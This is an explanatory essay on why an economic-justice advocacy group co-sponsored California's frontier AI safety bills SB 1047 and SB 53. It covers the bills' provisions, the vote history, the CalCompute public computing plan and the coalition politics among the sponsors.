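# Why an economic-justice group co-sponsored California's frontier AI safety bills

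## The two bills and the groups that sponsored them

Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) is an advocacy group that campaigns for guaranteed income, action against monopolies, and public alternatives to private services. In 2024 and 2025 it co-sponsored two California bills on the risk that an artificial intelligence model might help cause mass deaths or very large damage. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. ESCAA's co-sponsors on both bills were organizations that work mainly on AI safety.

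Both bills set rules for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which the bills defined largely by the amount of computation used to train them. Both also included a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster that would give university researchers and start-ups access to "compute", meaning the chips, data centers and cloud services that AI work needs. The two parts have somewhat different aims, since the safety rules restrain the largest developers while CalCompute would help other people build AI.

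### What a co-sponsor does

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is a legislator. In California, the legislator whose name is on the bill is its author, and the sponsor is the person or group that brought the author the idea or the wording, as Micheli explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (2024). A lobbyist may write an entire bill and then find a member to introduce it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers and lobbyists hustle to write hundreds of bills* (2019). When several groups share the role, they are co-sponsors.

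Sponsors usually keep working on a bill after it is drafted. KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, a 2015 investigation by the San Francisco public broadcaster, describes sponsors who write talking points, lobby members and lead the testimony at hearings. "You are a partner along the way," one former lobbyist told the station. Others defined sponsorship more narrowly. The California Labor Federation said it meant working closely with the bill's author and helping to run a public campaign.

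A sponsor has no vote, and only legislators can introduce, amend or pass a bill. An endorser does less than a sponsor and may only lend its name. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a summary that legislative staff prepared for the final Senate vote, lists ESCAA, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's source, followed by about 45 other supporters, including the union SEIU California and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. National bill trackers can use "sponsor" to mean a legislator, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* does when it counts two Democratic sponsors for the bill.

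Outside sponsorship is common in Sacramento. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, found that 40 percent of the bills introduced between 1993 and 2014 listed an outside sponsor, as did more than 60 percent of those that became law. Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass after Kroeger matched bills on several other characteristics, although groups may also prefer to sponsor bills that look likely to pass.

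The sponsor label is limited evidence of a group's role in a bill. KQED found that no rule requires a bill's author to name a sponsor, and lobbying reports show which bills a group worked on but not what it did. KQED counted named sponsors on only 15 percent of bills in the 2013–14 session. Capitol staff and lobbyists linked the low figure to a critical newspaper series in 2010, after which many offices stopped volunteering the names. When a staff analysis lists a sponsor, the information comes from the author's office. ESCAA's listing on SB 53 therefore shows that Wiener's office acknowledged it as a partner, but not how much of the text ESCAA wrote.

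### Economic Security California Action

ESCAA is the California affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, the advocacy arm of the national Economic Security Project. Natalie Foster, Dorian Warren and Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes started the national project in 2016 with a commitment to spend $10 million over two years on exploring unconditional cash payments. The Economic Security Project's public page on ESCAA, *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State*, lists staff and programs but no donors. A 2025 version of the page listed Teri Olle as vice president of ESCAA.

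The organization worked on cash assistance before it worked on AI. With Michael Tubbs, then mayor of Stockton, it worked on a guaranteed income trial that gave 125 residents $500 a month with no conditions. It describes this as the first such demonstration led by an American mayor. By Economic Security Project's count, the effort has since grown to 130 pilots reaching 40,000 people, including more than 30 pilots and 10,000 people in California. The group also says it helped expand two state tax credits for low-income households in 2019, the California Earned Income Tax Credit and the Young Child Tax Credit, and it works with Los Angeles County to connect eligible families with credits they have not claimed. It continued this work after taking up AI. In June 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly, ESCAA put out a statement on a bill to provide guaranteed income to homeless high school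 seniors.

ESCAA also works on corporate concentration. It helped set up the California Antimonopoly Table, a network of organizations that oppose concentrated corporate power, and it supports campaigns against restrictive contracts, large mergers and the biggest technology companies. In 2025 it campaigned for a ban on algorithmic price fixing, in which competing firms use software to coordinate prices. On September 11, one day before the Assembly voted on SB 53, it announced that the Senate had approved that legislation.

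The third line, and the one closest to CalCompute, is the public option, a service that government provides alongside private ones to widen access and put pressure on the market. ESCAA's standard example is CalRx, California's program to supply low-cost medicines where the state thinks the private drug market has failed. ESCAA has promoted CalRx as a model for other sectors, and a public computing cluster applies the same idea to AI.

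### The safety sponsors

Three other organizations shared the sponsor's role, two on each bill.

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research and public education on the dangers of advanced AI. It is best known for its one-sentence statement in May 2023 that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The center's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047.

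Encode, which was called Encode Justice at the time of SB 1047, co-sponsored both bills. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while in high school, to campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessment. It began as a youth civil rights group and took up catastrophic risk later.

Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that works on legislation to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, joined the sponsors for SB 53. It led the coalition letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses printed as the main argument for the bill.

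### What the bills contained

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, applied to developers of any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. A lower threshold, including a cost of more than $10 million, applied to further training of such a model. The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, put duties on these developers before training began. They would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write and follow a safety protocol, publishing a redacted copy. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered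 mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. The bill prohibited release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. It also required an independent audit every year from 2026, a report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of a safety incident, and protection for whistleblowers. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, which comes to more than $10 million for a model above the main threshold. Under a separate section, a 14-member consortium within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) was to design the CalCompute cluster, preferably for the University of California to host, but the section would have taken effect only once a state budget provided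 money for it.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes its most extensive requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses summarized as events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also follow the framework and publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model. Developers that meet only the computing threshold must publish a more limited report. The large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of their models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, or 24 hours if the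 threat is imminent. The law protects employees who raise concerns and caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. It leaves out SB 1047's mandatory audits, its shutdown requirement and its prohibition on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, so companies must disclose their approach to safety but don't have to meet a standard set by the state. CalCompute returned in much the same form, again as a GovOps consortium that would plan a computing cluster but not build it. According to the summary in California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), even the planning depends on the legislature appropriating money for it.

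### From introduction to signature

Kohler (2024) reported in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, gave it measured support after some of the company's suggested amendments were adopted. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would stifle innovation. When Newsom vetoed it, he acknowledged the urgency of the problem but wanted a framework that was based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology. He then convened a working group led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended greater transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, and *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's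 world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the governor's office, described the law as a response to the report's recommendations.

The dates and votes below come from the legislative histories in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* and LegiScan. The Senate has 40 seats and the Assembly 80. The Assembly amended both Senate bills, so each needed a second Senate vote, called concurrence, before it could go to the governor.

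| Date | Bill | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2024 | SB 1047 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| May 21, 2024 | SB 1047 | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| August 28, 2024 | SB 1047 | Assembly passes an amended version, 48–16 |
| August 29, 2024 | SB 1047 | Senate concurs, 30–9 |
| September 29, 2024 | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoes the bill |
| January 7, 2025 | SB 53 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| May 28, 2025 | SB 53 | Senate passes it, 37–0 |
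| September 12, 2025 | SB 53 | Assembly passes an amended version, 59–7 |
| September 13, 2025 | SB 53 | Senate concurs, 29–8 |
| September 29, 2025 | SB 53 | Newsom signs the bill |

Some accounts give slightly different totals for SB 1047, 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. The official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 members in favor and 16 against. The Assembly count of 45–7 for SB 53 in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' summary is provisional because the summary went to print before the roll call was available.

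The Senate's unanimous vote in May 2025 was on an earlier version of SB 53 than the one Newsom signed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the bill that spring consisted of CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The requirement that developers publish safety frameworks was added later, in the Assembly, and eight senators opposed the bill when it returned to them in September.

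## The economic-justice case: safety rules and public computing as checks on corporate power

ESCAA gave its reasons for sponsoring the two bills in press statements between February 2024 and September 2025, most of which quote Teri Olle, then the group's director. Natalie Foster, president of the national Economic Security Project, gave the longest account of the computing plan in *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, a January 2025 essay for the California news site CalMatters. Together these texts make an argument in four steps. A few companies control the computing power behind AI, and therefore control AI. Those companies answer to investors and will not regulate themselves. The public should therefore set the safety terms by law. But safety rules alone leave the same companies owning the computing power, so the state should also offer some of its own.

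Neither Olle nor Foster presented the steps in this order, and both left the last step mostly implied. Together, the steps are still the simplest explanation of why an economic-justice group would want CalCompute in a bill about catastrophic risk.

### Who owns the computing power

Foster called compute "the highway system of the AI revolution." Foster wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate it, and that small and mid-sized start-ups are kept out because nobody can train an advanced model without access to machines on that scale. Olle had made a similar point when Wiener introduced SB 1047, saying in Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024) that people with ideas for a breakthrough in science or medicine often lack the tools to pursue them.

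Foster and Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, gave a more detailed version of this argument in Politico's *How States Can Keep Big Tech from Dominating AI* (2024). They described AI as a supply chain, or "stack." Applications such as ChatGPT, at the top, depend on models, which depend on cloud computing, which depends on chips. There is less competition at each level down. Three companies dominate the cloud, Nvidia dominates the design of advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the equipment TSMC needs.

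The evidence of concentration at the lower levels is strong. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman 2024) cites estimates that Nvidia held between 80 and 95 percent of the market for AI chips. It is less clear that owning the cloud amounts to controlling AI. Sitaraman's later and shorter version of the case, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the model level as "more competitive," with OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic in the lead, although all four are heavily funded.

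The bills' safety duties fall mainly on companies that develop models, while the argument about compute is aimed at companies that own data centers. Google develops models and owns data centers on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic are known for their models, and OpenAI's ChatGPT has run on Microsoft's cloud. Olle's term "Big Tech" covered both groups, but SB 53 places no duties on a cloud company for renting out its machines.

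### The lesson of social media

In June 2024, after technology companies and investors criticized SB 1047, Economic Security Project Action (2024) published a reply from Olle. Olle said that the companies were using "their monopoly power and massive budgets" to sway policymakers, and that the history of the internet and social media showed the industry could not be trusted to put the public interest above profit.

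Olle returned to the comparison in a telephone interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, whose article *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* appeared in the left-wing magazine Jacobin the day after the veto. Olle said the last comparable moment was the arrival of social media, when "we blinked," and that the country was still dealing with the results. Other supporters of the bill used the same analogy. A young Californian writing in CalMatters (2024) said that leaving social media companies alone had led to mental health crises, election interference and lost privacy.

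The analogy contains a claim about timing and a claim about motive. Narechania and Sitaraman support the claim about timing with the Collingridge dilemma, which comes from a 1980 book on the social control of technology. Early in a technology's life, regulators know too little about it to act with confidence. By the time they know enough, the industry has become powerful enough to delay or weaken the rules. Waiting for better information can therefore mean never regulating. Narechania and Sitaraman also cite Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, who argued that self-regulation lets an industry write standards around its own interests.

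The claim about motive needs more care, because the leading AI companies had already promised to take some safety measures. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) describes the bill's safety provisions as turning these voluntary commitments into law. The better argument is that nobody can enforce a voluntary commitment. Wiener made this argument after the veto, in Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It holds even if the companies are acting in good faith, because their priorities may change when safety becomes expensive.

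Critics thought that regret over social media was a poor guide to lawmaking. *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse*, an article on the technology news site Techdirt, described supporters as people who believed they had missed their chance with social media and now felt a need to overcorrect. This criticism points to a gap in the analogy, though it does not answer the point about enforcement. The harms of social media built up over years and in public view, whereas the bills dealt with sudden events that had not yet happened. Experience with social media may be a reason to act early, but it offers little help in deciding how a developer should prevent a biological attack.

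### Where safety and corporate power meet

ESCAA connected AI safety to corporate power most directly on August 28, 2024, the day the Assembly passed SB 1047. In Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), Olle urged Newsom to sign the bill so that a few chief executives and investors could not use their wealth and influence "to decide what's safe and beneficial for millions of Americans." On this view, catastrophic risk is also a problem of power, because a company that trains a dangerous model makes a decision about other people's safety without giving them a say.

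This argument is about who has the right to decide, and it would apply equally to a small company with a dangerous model. It also doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thought the risk was remote could still object to letting companies judge risks they profit from taking.

A year later, in ESCAA's September 2025 statement on the Assembly vote, Olle went further and said that public safety is at risk when a handful of giants control a market. That makes concentration itself a cause of danger, but ESCAA did not explain there how concentration endangers the public.

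Narechania and Sitaraman offer a possible explanation, though it fits some harms better than others. They give the example of a company that dominates the market for cancer-diagnosis software because it owns the underlying data. With no serious competitor, it has less reason to make the software more accurate. More competition might help, though they don't promise that it would. For deliberate misuse, however, they suggest that regulators may do best to focus on the bottlenecks that every user has to pass through, for example by making cloud companies liable for what customers do or requiring users to have a license. Much of what SB 1047 covered, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on infrastructure, involves deliberate misuse, where having only a few large suppliers may make control easier.

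The co-sponsors described the bill differently in their joint release on the veto. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned that catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice mentioned power grids and biological weapons. Olle spoke of a "deep pocketed tech industry" protecting its profits and a hands-off regulatory environment.

ESCAA usually presented CalCompute alongside the safety rules without connecting the two. When the Senate passed SB 1047, Olle said that "beyond regulating the largest models," the bill would create CalCompute, and Economic Security California Action (2024) presented the cluster as a way for researchers and start-ups without hundreds of millions of dollars to use AI. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Olle used similar wording in Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government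 Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), introducing the public option as "in addition to" the safety standards. At the launch of SB 1047, Olle did call publicly minded AI development a "safeguard," but against abuses by companies seeking market dominance.

ESCAA could have tied CalCompute more closely to AI safety. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 described CalCompute as a cluster to support "AI research and safety testing," which would give people outside the companies the means to check the companies' models. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, add that a government that builds its own AI systems gains expertise that also helps it regulate. ESCAA made little use of either point. The uses it suggested for CalCompute were medical research, climate change and disaster response, which are good reasons for a public cluster but don't depend on AI carrying catastrophic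 risk.

### Access to AI, more than income from it

Despite its history with guaranteed income and tax credits, ESCAA said little about what AI will do to people's earnings. In nine statements it posted on the two bills, it did not mention wages, jobs, workers or redistribution. It referred repeatedly to a "handful" of companies and to opening up, or "democratizing," access. In a CalMatters essay, Foster predicts that AI will reshape sectors from health care to manufacturing but does not discuss the people who work in them.

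ESCAA came closest to addressing household budgets when it paired SB 53 with AB 325, the bill against algorithmic price fixing. In April 2025 it promoted the two together as a way to "level the playing field" and bring down costs (Economic Security California Action, 2025). It did so again in August in *California Legislature Advances Bills to Democratize AI Access* (Economic Security California Action, 2025), where Olle said the bills would help restore economic competition. The passages about family budgets concerned groceries and housing, which AB 325 covered, while SB 53's contribution was access to AI.

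Inequality did come up in the wider campaign. In October 2023, before either bill existed, Foster warned in Economic Security Project's *New Poll* (2023) of a market that "deepens political and economic inequities" and exploits vulnerable people. Narechania and Sitaraman explain how that might happen. A concentrated industry sends its profits to a few executives and shareholders, and wealthy people and companies then have more influence over politics, including tax and labor law. ESCAA could have used this reasoning to support SB 1047 and SB 53, but it mostly talked about entrepreneurs. Olle called CalCompute an investment in "the American entrepreneurial spirit" and, in NationofChange's *California Assembly introduces law to advance safety of artificial intelligence* (2025), compared it with California's public spending on stem cell research and higher education.

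Other critics of the industry put working people first. In *A Roadmap for Action*, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued that the industry has a basic incentive to harm working families' interests, and that talk of existential risk is often remote from their lives. ESCAA was willing to work alongside people who talk about existential risk, but it chose different language.

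The choice of language was probably partly tactical. Critics mainly argued that both bills would stifle innovation, and supporters could answer that directly by pointing to a public cluster for start-ups, but not by arguing about wages. But the language also fits what CalCompute would do. It would not pay households or tax profits. If it succeeded, more people could build AI, and any benefit to low-income Californians would come indirectly, through whatever those people built.

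### The antimonopoly theory

ESCAA was in close contact with the people who had written about a public option for AI. Foster's essay recommends Sitaraman's work. In October 2024, the Economic Security Project, the Mozilla Foundation and Sitaraman's center at Vanderbilt held a workshop in Washington on the design of public AI. Economic Security Project's *New Research Offers Blueprint to Build Public AI* (2024) announced the workshop two days beforehand. Sitaraman and Parek thank Olle, among others.

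Narechania and Sitaraman explain that, in theory, a public option and its private competitors push each other to do better. A private company that raises prices or lets quality slip will lose customers to the public service, which has to perform well because its users can also leave. As evidence of the second effect, they cite garbage collection in Minneapolis, where the city's service became cheaper and more productive after private collectors began to compete with it. Foster offered the Postal Service and broadband as examples of shared infrastructure, and stressed that a public cloud would be "complementary" and would not replace private providers.

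Narechania and Sitaraman present the public option as one tool among several. They want rules that shape the market in advance, because antitrust cases are slow, deal with one company at a time, and have become hard to win. To prove predatory pricing, for instance, a plaintiff must show that the company was likely to recover its losses from selling below cost.

Their most far-reaching remedy is structural separation, which limits the lines of business a company can enter. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies they held a stake in, to keep them from favoring their own freight. The equivalent in AI would stop a cloud company from also owning models or applications. A milder rule would let a company operate at several levels but require it to give every customer the same access and published prices. Interoperability rules would make it easier to switch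 clouds, much as telephone customers can keep their number when they change provider. The two professors also discuss cooperatives, in which researchers or other users would own and govern a cloud. They want government subsidies for chipmaking to support new competitors as well as the leaders.

SB 1047 as introduced contained one of these tools besides CalCompute. Foster and Sitaraman wrote in Politico that the bill would require equal access and nondiscriminatory prices for cloud services and large models. Neither bill included structural separation, interoperability rules or cooperatives. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, made structural separation a central demand in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, including the option of forcing the largest companies to sell their cloud businesses.

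Industry resistance seems a more likely explanation for the difference than public opinion. In the Vanderbilt center's 2023 poll of 1,006 people, which the Economic Security Project published, 68 percent supported breaking up the big AI companies and 73 percent supported a public cloud to compete with them. A forced separation would take away a large part of Amazon's and Google's business, while a public cluster takes nothing from them. Sitaraman and Parek described CalCompute as the "uncontroversial" part of SB 1047. The lack of controversy made it easier to pass than the other remedies, but it is also a reason to doubt that CalCompute would trouble the companies much.

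### How much public computing $400 million buys

Foster pointed to New York's Empire AI as a sign that public computing was making progress. Empire AI is a computing center at the University at Buffalo for a group of universities in the state. According to Sitaraman and Parek, it began with $275 million from the state and $125 million from the universities and private partners, and New York announced another $90 million in February 2025.

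Amazon, Google and Microsoft each spend more than $50 billion a year on data centers and other capital projects. Even by this low estimate, the three together spend more in a day than Empire AI's entire founding budget of $400 million.

Narechania and Sitaraman put the cost of an H100, the advanced Nvidia chip released in 2022, at $40,000. At that price, Empire AI's original $400 million budget would buy 10,000 of them, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. Google had already built one supercomputer with 26,000. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so Empire AI's original budget would pay for fewer than four such training runs, even if it were spent on nothing else.

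A cluster of this size could not force the three companies to lower their prices. Foster and Sitaraman acknowledged in Politico that CalCompute and Empire AI would both need "a lot more funding," and that with enough of it CalCompute might eventually "add a little competition" to the cloud market. The figures support this modest claim, but not the larger ones that ESCAA and its parent organization made later. ESCAA said in September 2025 that CalCompute would disrupt the concentration of AI infrastructure, and Economic Security Project said in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) that it would "dilute this concentrated market."

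Empire AI is also an imperfect model for what ESCAA wanted. Only people affiliated with its member institutions can use it. Foster and Sitaraman called it a public option in 2024, but a year later Sitaraman and Parek classified it as a "networked collaboration," in which the state mainly provides funding and the universities run the project. Sitaraman and Parek reserve the term "public option" for systems that government both funds and runs, such as Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, which is open to companies as well as public researchers. ESCAA wanted start-ups to have access to CalCompute, which would bring it closer to the Japanese system.

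Another objection is that a public cluster still has to buy its equipment. Sitaraman and Parek warn that government computing projects could strengthen the dominant chipmakers even while increasing competition elsewhere. This complicates the argument in the Politico essay, because Foster and Sitaraman found the least competition in chips. Much of the money California spent to free researchers from three cloud companies could go to Nvidia.

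How serious the problem is depends on what the state buys. If it rents time from Amazon or Microsoft and passes it on to researchers, it becomes another large customer of the companies it is trying to check. Narechania and Sitaraman raised this concern about the National AI Research Resource, a federal plan to give researchers access to computing, and urged the government to make it "a true public option." If the state owns the machines, it avoids the cloud companies but still needs chips. Britain tried to avoid depending on one chipmaker when it built Dawn, a supercomputer at Cambridge. Its designers chose Intel chips because Nvidia's software works only with Nvidia's hardware, which would have made it hard to switch later. Sitaraman and Parek thought it was too early to know whether the choice would hurt the machine's performance.

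Some people who work in the industry doubt that academics and officials understand it well enough to plan such projects. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024), who works on AI infrastructure, reviewed a paper that Sitaraman wrote with another colleague. Lockwood complained that papers on the government's role in AI often describe the world as it was six months earlier, which is a long time in the industry. A public cluster faces a similar problem, since its chips may be out of date before a legislature agrees to replace them.

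Supporters can reply that public computing can be useful without matching the private companies' capacity. A graduate student who cannot pay commercial prices does not benefit from the size of Amazon's data centers, and their project may depend on access to a few hundred chips. According to Sitaraman and Parek, researchers have used Britain's public systems for climate modeling, nuclear energy and biomedical work, including some simulations that had previously been impossible. At the time of the Washington workshop, Nik Marda of Mozilla said in the Economic Security Project release that many useful applications of AI will never earn a profit, so companies do not pursue them on any scale.

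This is a good defense of CalCompute, but it changes the plan's purpose. It supports a public cluster as a service to people the market leaves out, as a public library serves people who can't buy every book they need. It does not show that the cluster would limit what Amazon, Google or Microsoft can do. At New York's level of spending, any real check on the companies would have to come from the safety rules, the part of the bills that ESCAA's partners cared about most.

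## The safety groups' case for a broad alliance

The safety sponsors said less publicly about why they wanted ESCAA as a partner than ESCAA said about the technology companies. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave their fullest explanation in an August 2024 interview, but he was speaking about coalitions in general. A more colorful account of how the two causes came together is secondhand, and part of it appears to be wrong.

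### How the joint bill came about

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read by people who worry about AI risk, published that account in October 2024, soon after the veto. He described ESCAA's parent organization as a "generic progressive nonprofit" that wanted to spread the benefits of AI and had come up with the idea of CalCompute. "Apparently someone made some kind of deal," he wrote, and the nonprofit's proposals ended up in the same bill as the safety advocates'.

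Alexander supported the bill but wrote about the campaign as an outsider. His one personal connection was a former girlfriend who had explained AI risk to a state senator. The rest of his information came from anonymous supporters of the bill. He did not say who made the deal, when, or on what terms, and his use of "apparently" suggests that he was not sure. The passage is therefore weak evidence of how the bill came to be written, though it is useful for understanding how some safety advocates saw the alliance.

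Wiener traces the bill to the technology industry. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he recalled that start-up founders and people working at AI labs had asked him to talk about safety. At a series of dinners and salons he attended, people worried that the public was relying on companies' non-binding pledges. In an earlier Lawfare interview, Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), he said he had started work a year and a half before, which would be early 2023.

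In September 2023 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill," which outlines a proposal for comment before the full text is written. It already combined safety testing with CalCompute, a computing cluster. His office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that the cluster built on Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud. The office named one organization it had consulted on the bill, the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, and did not mention ESCAA.

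Calvin told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization concerned with AI risk, that Wiener published the outline and then looked for groups to help turn it into detailed legislation. Wiener contacted the three groups that became the sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, ESCAA and Encode Justice, and they worked on the technical detail.

If Calvin has the order right, Wiener had combined CalCompute with the safety rules before he recruited any of the sponsors, so ESCAA did not bring it to the safety groups as a condition of joining. There may have been informal contact earlier, since Wiener's office said it had consulted widely in industry and academia. ESCAA did contribute to the plan. The podcast episode *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?* credits Olle with "a hand in" CalCompute, and the bill that Wiener introduced in February 2024 included a rule on fair cloud pricing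 that his office had not listed in September. But at the launch, ESCAA praised Wiener for "spearheading this endeavor." Most likely Wiener's office adapted the idea from Stanford, and ESCAA then helped develop and promote it.

CalCompute, the bill's proposed computing cluster, was politically useful to Wiener whether or not an economic-justice group supported it. In 2023 his office said CalCompute would keep California at the center of AI innovation and support research into developing large AI systems safely. He told Semafor, in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, that similar programs elsewhere had focused on academic research. A cluster that start-ups could use gave a bill regulating AI companies something to offer the rest of the industry. Roy Bahat, the head of the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta, welcomed the outline on roughly those terms, as a combination of public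 money for research and appropriate limits on AI.

### What a wider coalition offered

Calvin's interviewer asked whether safety advocates might be spending limited political capital on a bill that could look badly designed within a year. Calvin was uncertain but tended to think political capital is "more like a muscle that you build." SB 1047 had drawn unexpected support from the service workers' union SEIU and other groups, and those relationships would still exist for the next bill. He cited another Wiener bill, on prosecuting car break-ins, which passed only after about three attempts. He also admitted that SB 1047's opponents had been building their own coalition.

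This argument favors keeping an alliance together over several years, and some of the same people did so. Calvin moved to Encode, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin* describes him as a central figure behind SB 53. Thomas Woodside, introduced on Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Precision-Guided Podcast* as a policy analyst at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, went on to co-found Secure AI Project. After working with ESCAA on a bill that failed, both men joined it in sponsoring another.

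Encode also built broad coalitions in its 2025 campaign against a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. Encode AI (2025) reported that it had organized five open letters, which together represented more than 150 organizations and 850 parents.

A wider base mattered in Sacramento because Democrats hold large majorities in both houses, and many of them have long worked with unions and anti-poverty campaigns. A research nonprofit concerned with biological weapons was a newcomer there. When Calvin listed the bill's supporters, he named SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation along with computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. ESCAA was part of the same political community as the union and the foundation.

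ESCAA also had more experience of state politics. It had campaigned for tax credits in California since at least 2019. Olle, a former attorney, had worked on state and local campaigns about toxic chemicals and hunger, and had chaired the board of Emerge California, which trains Democratic women to run for office. Calvin's legislative experience was a year in the US Senate, and Woodside had come from a research center at Georgetown University. Calvin did not give ESCAA's experience as a reason for working with it, so this part of the case is an inference. But Alexander thought inexperience had hurt the safety side. He wrote that the investors who lobbied against the bill had spent decades acquiring political influence, longer than the safety movement had existed.

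### The charge of serving the large companies

ESCAA's presence could also help safety advocates answer the long-standing accusation that talk of catastrophe serves the largest AI companies. One version of it concerns regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape an industry's rules to suit themselves. If only rich companies can afford safety tests, the tests protect them from start-ups. The other version, which comes mostly from the left, is that the companies encourage fear of future disasters because it makes their products seem powerful and draws attention away from the harm they do now.

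The bill's supporters usually answered the first version of this criticism by pointing to the bill's text. Calvin said Wiener had added the $100 million cost threshold partly in response to it. A company that can spend that much on training can also pay for testing, which Calvin expected to add a single-digit percentage to the cost. Wiener pointed out in August 2024 that Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would be odd if it had been written for their benefit.

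Neither man mentioned ESCAA in these replies, although it would have been a good answer to both versions, because an organization that wants to reduce the power of Google and Amazon has no obvious reason to sponsor a law that would protect them. Sneha Revanur of Encode made the point about the left more directly in an August 2024 conversation with the journalist Garrison Lovely. She rejected the choice between present and future harms and said that people worried about either were up against the same companies.

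Alexander complained that opponents kept calling the bill a plot by the big AI companies even after OpenAI, Google and Meta had come out against it. He thought those companies' opposition did more than the choice of sponsors to improve the movement's reputation on the left, because socialists could now see safety advocates opposing Silicon Valley billionaires.

### The "popular front" debate

After the veto, some safety advocates wondered whether to seek many more allies. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether they should join a "popular front," a 1930s term for alliances of left-wing and centrist parties against fascism. The alliance would back a single large bill combining SB 1047 with rules to address the concerns of unions and actors, disinformation, and other present-day harms.

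This alliance would have differed from the one with ESCAA because CalCompute put no new duties on AI developers, while Wiblin's bill would have added restrictions for each new partner. Dean Ball, a policy writer, urged safety advocates to avoid such an alliance and to break SB 1047 into smaller bills.

Alexander was open to the idea. A year earlier, he wrote, he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never have accepted such allies. He now thought both sides had moved. When nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, his side had concentrated on a runaway superintelligence, the one danger large enough to foresee. Since then, nearer dangers had become clearer, including AI-assisted bioterrorism and greater inequality, and some also worried the left.

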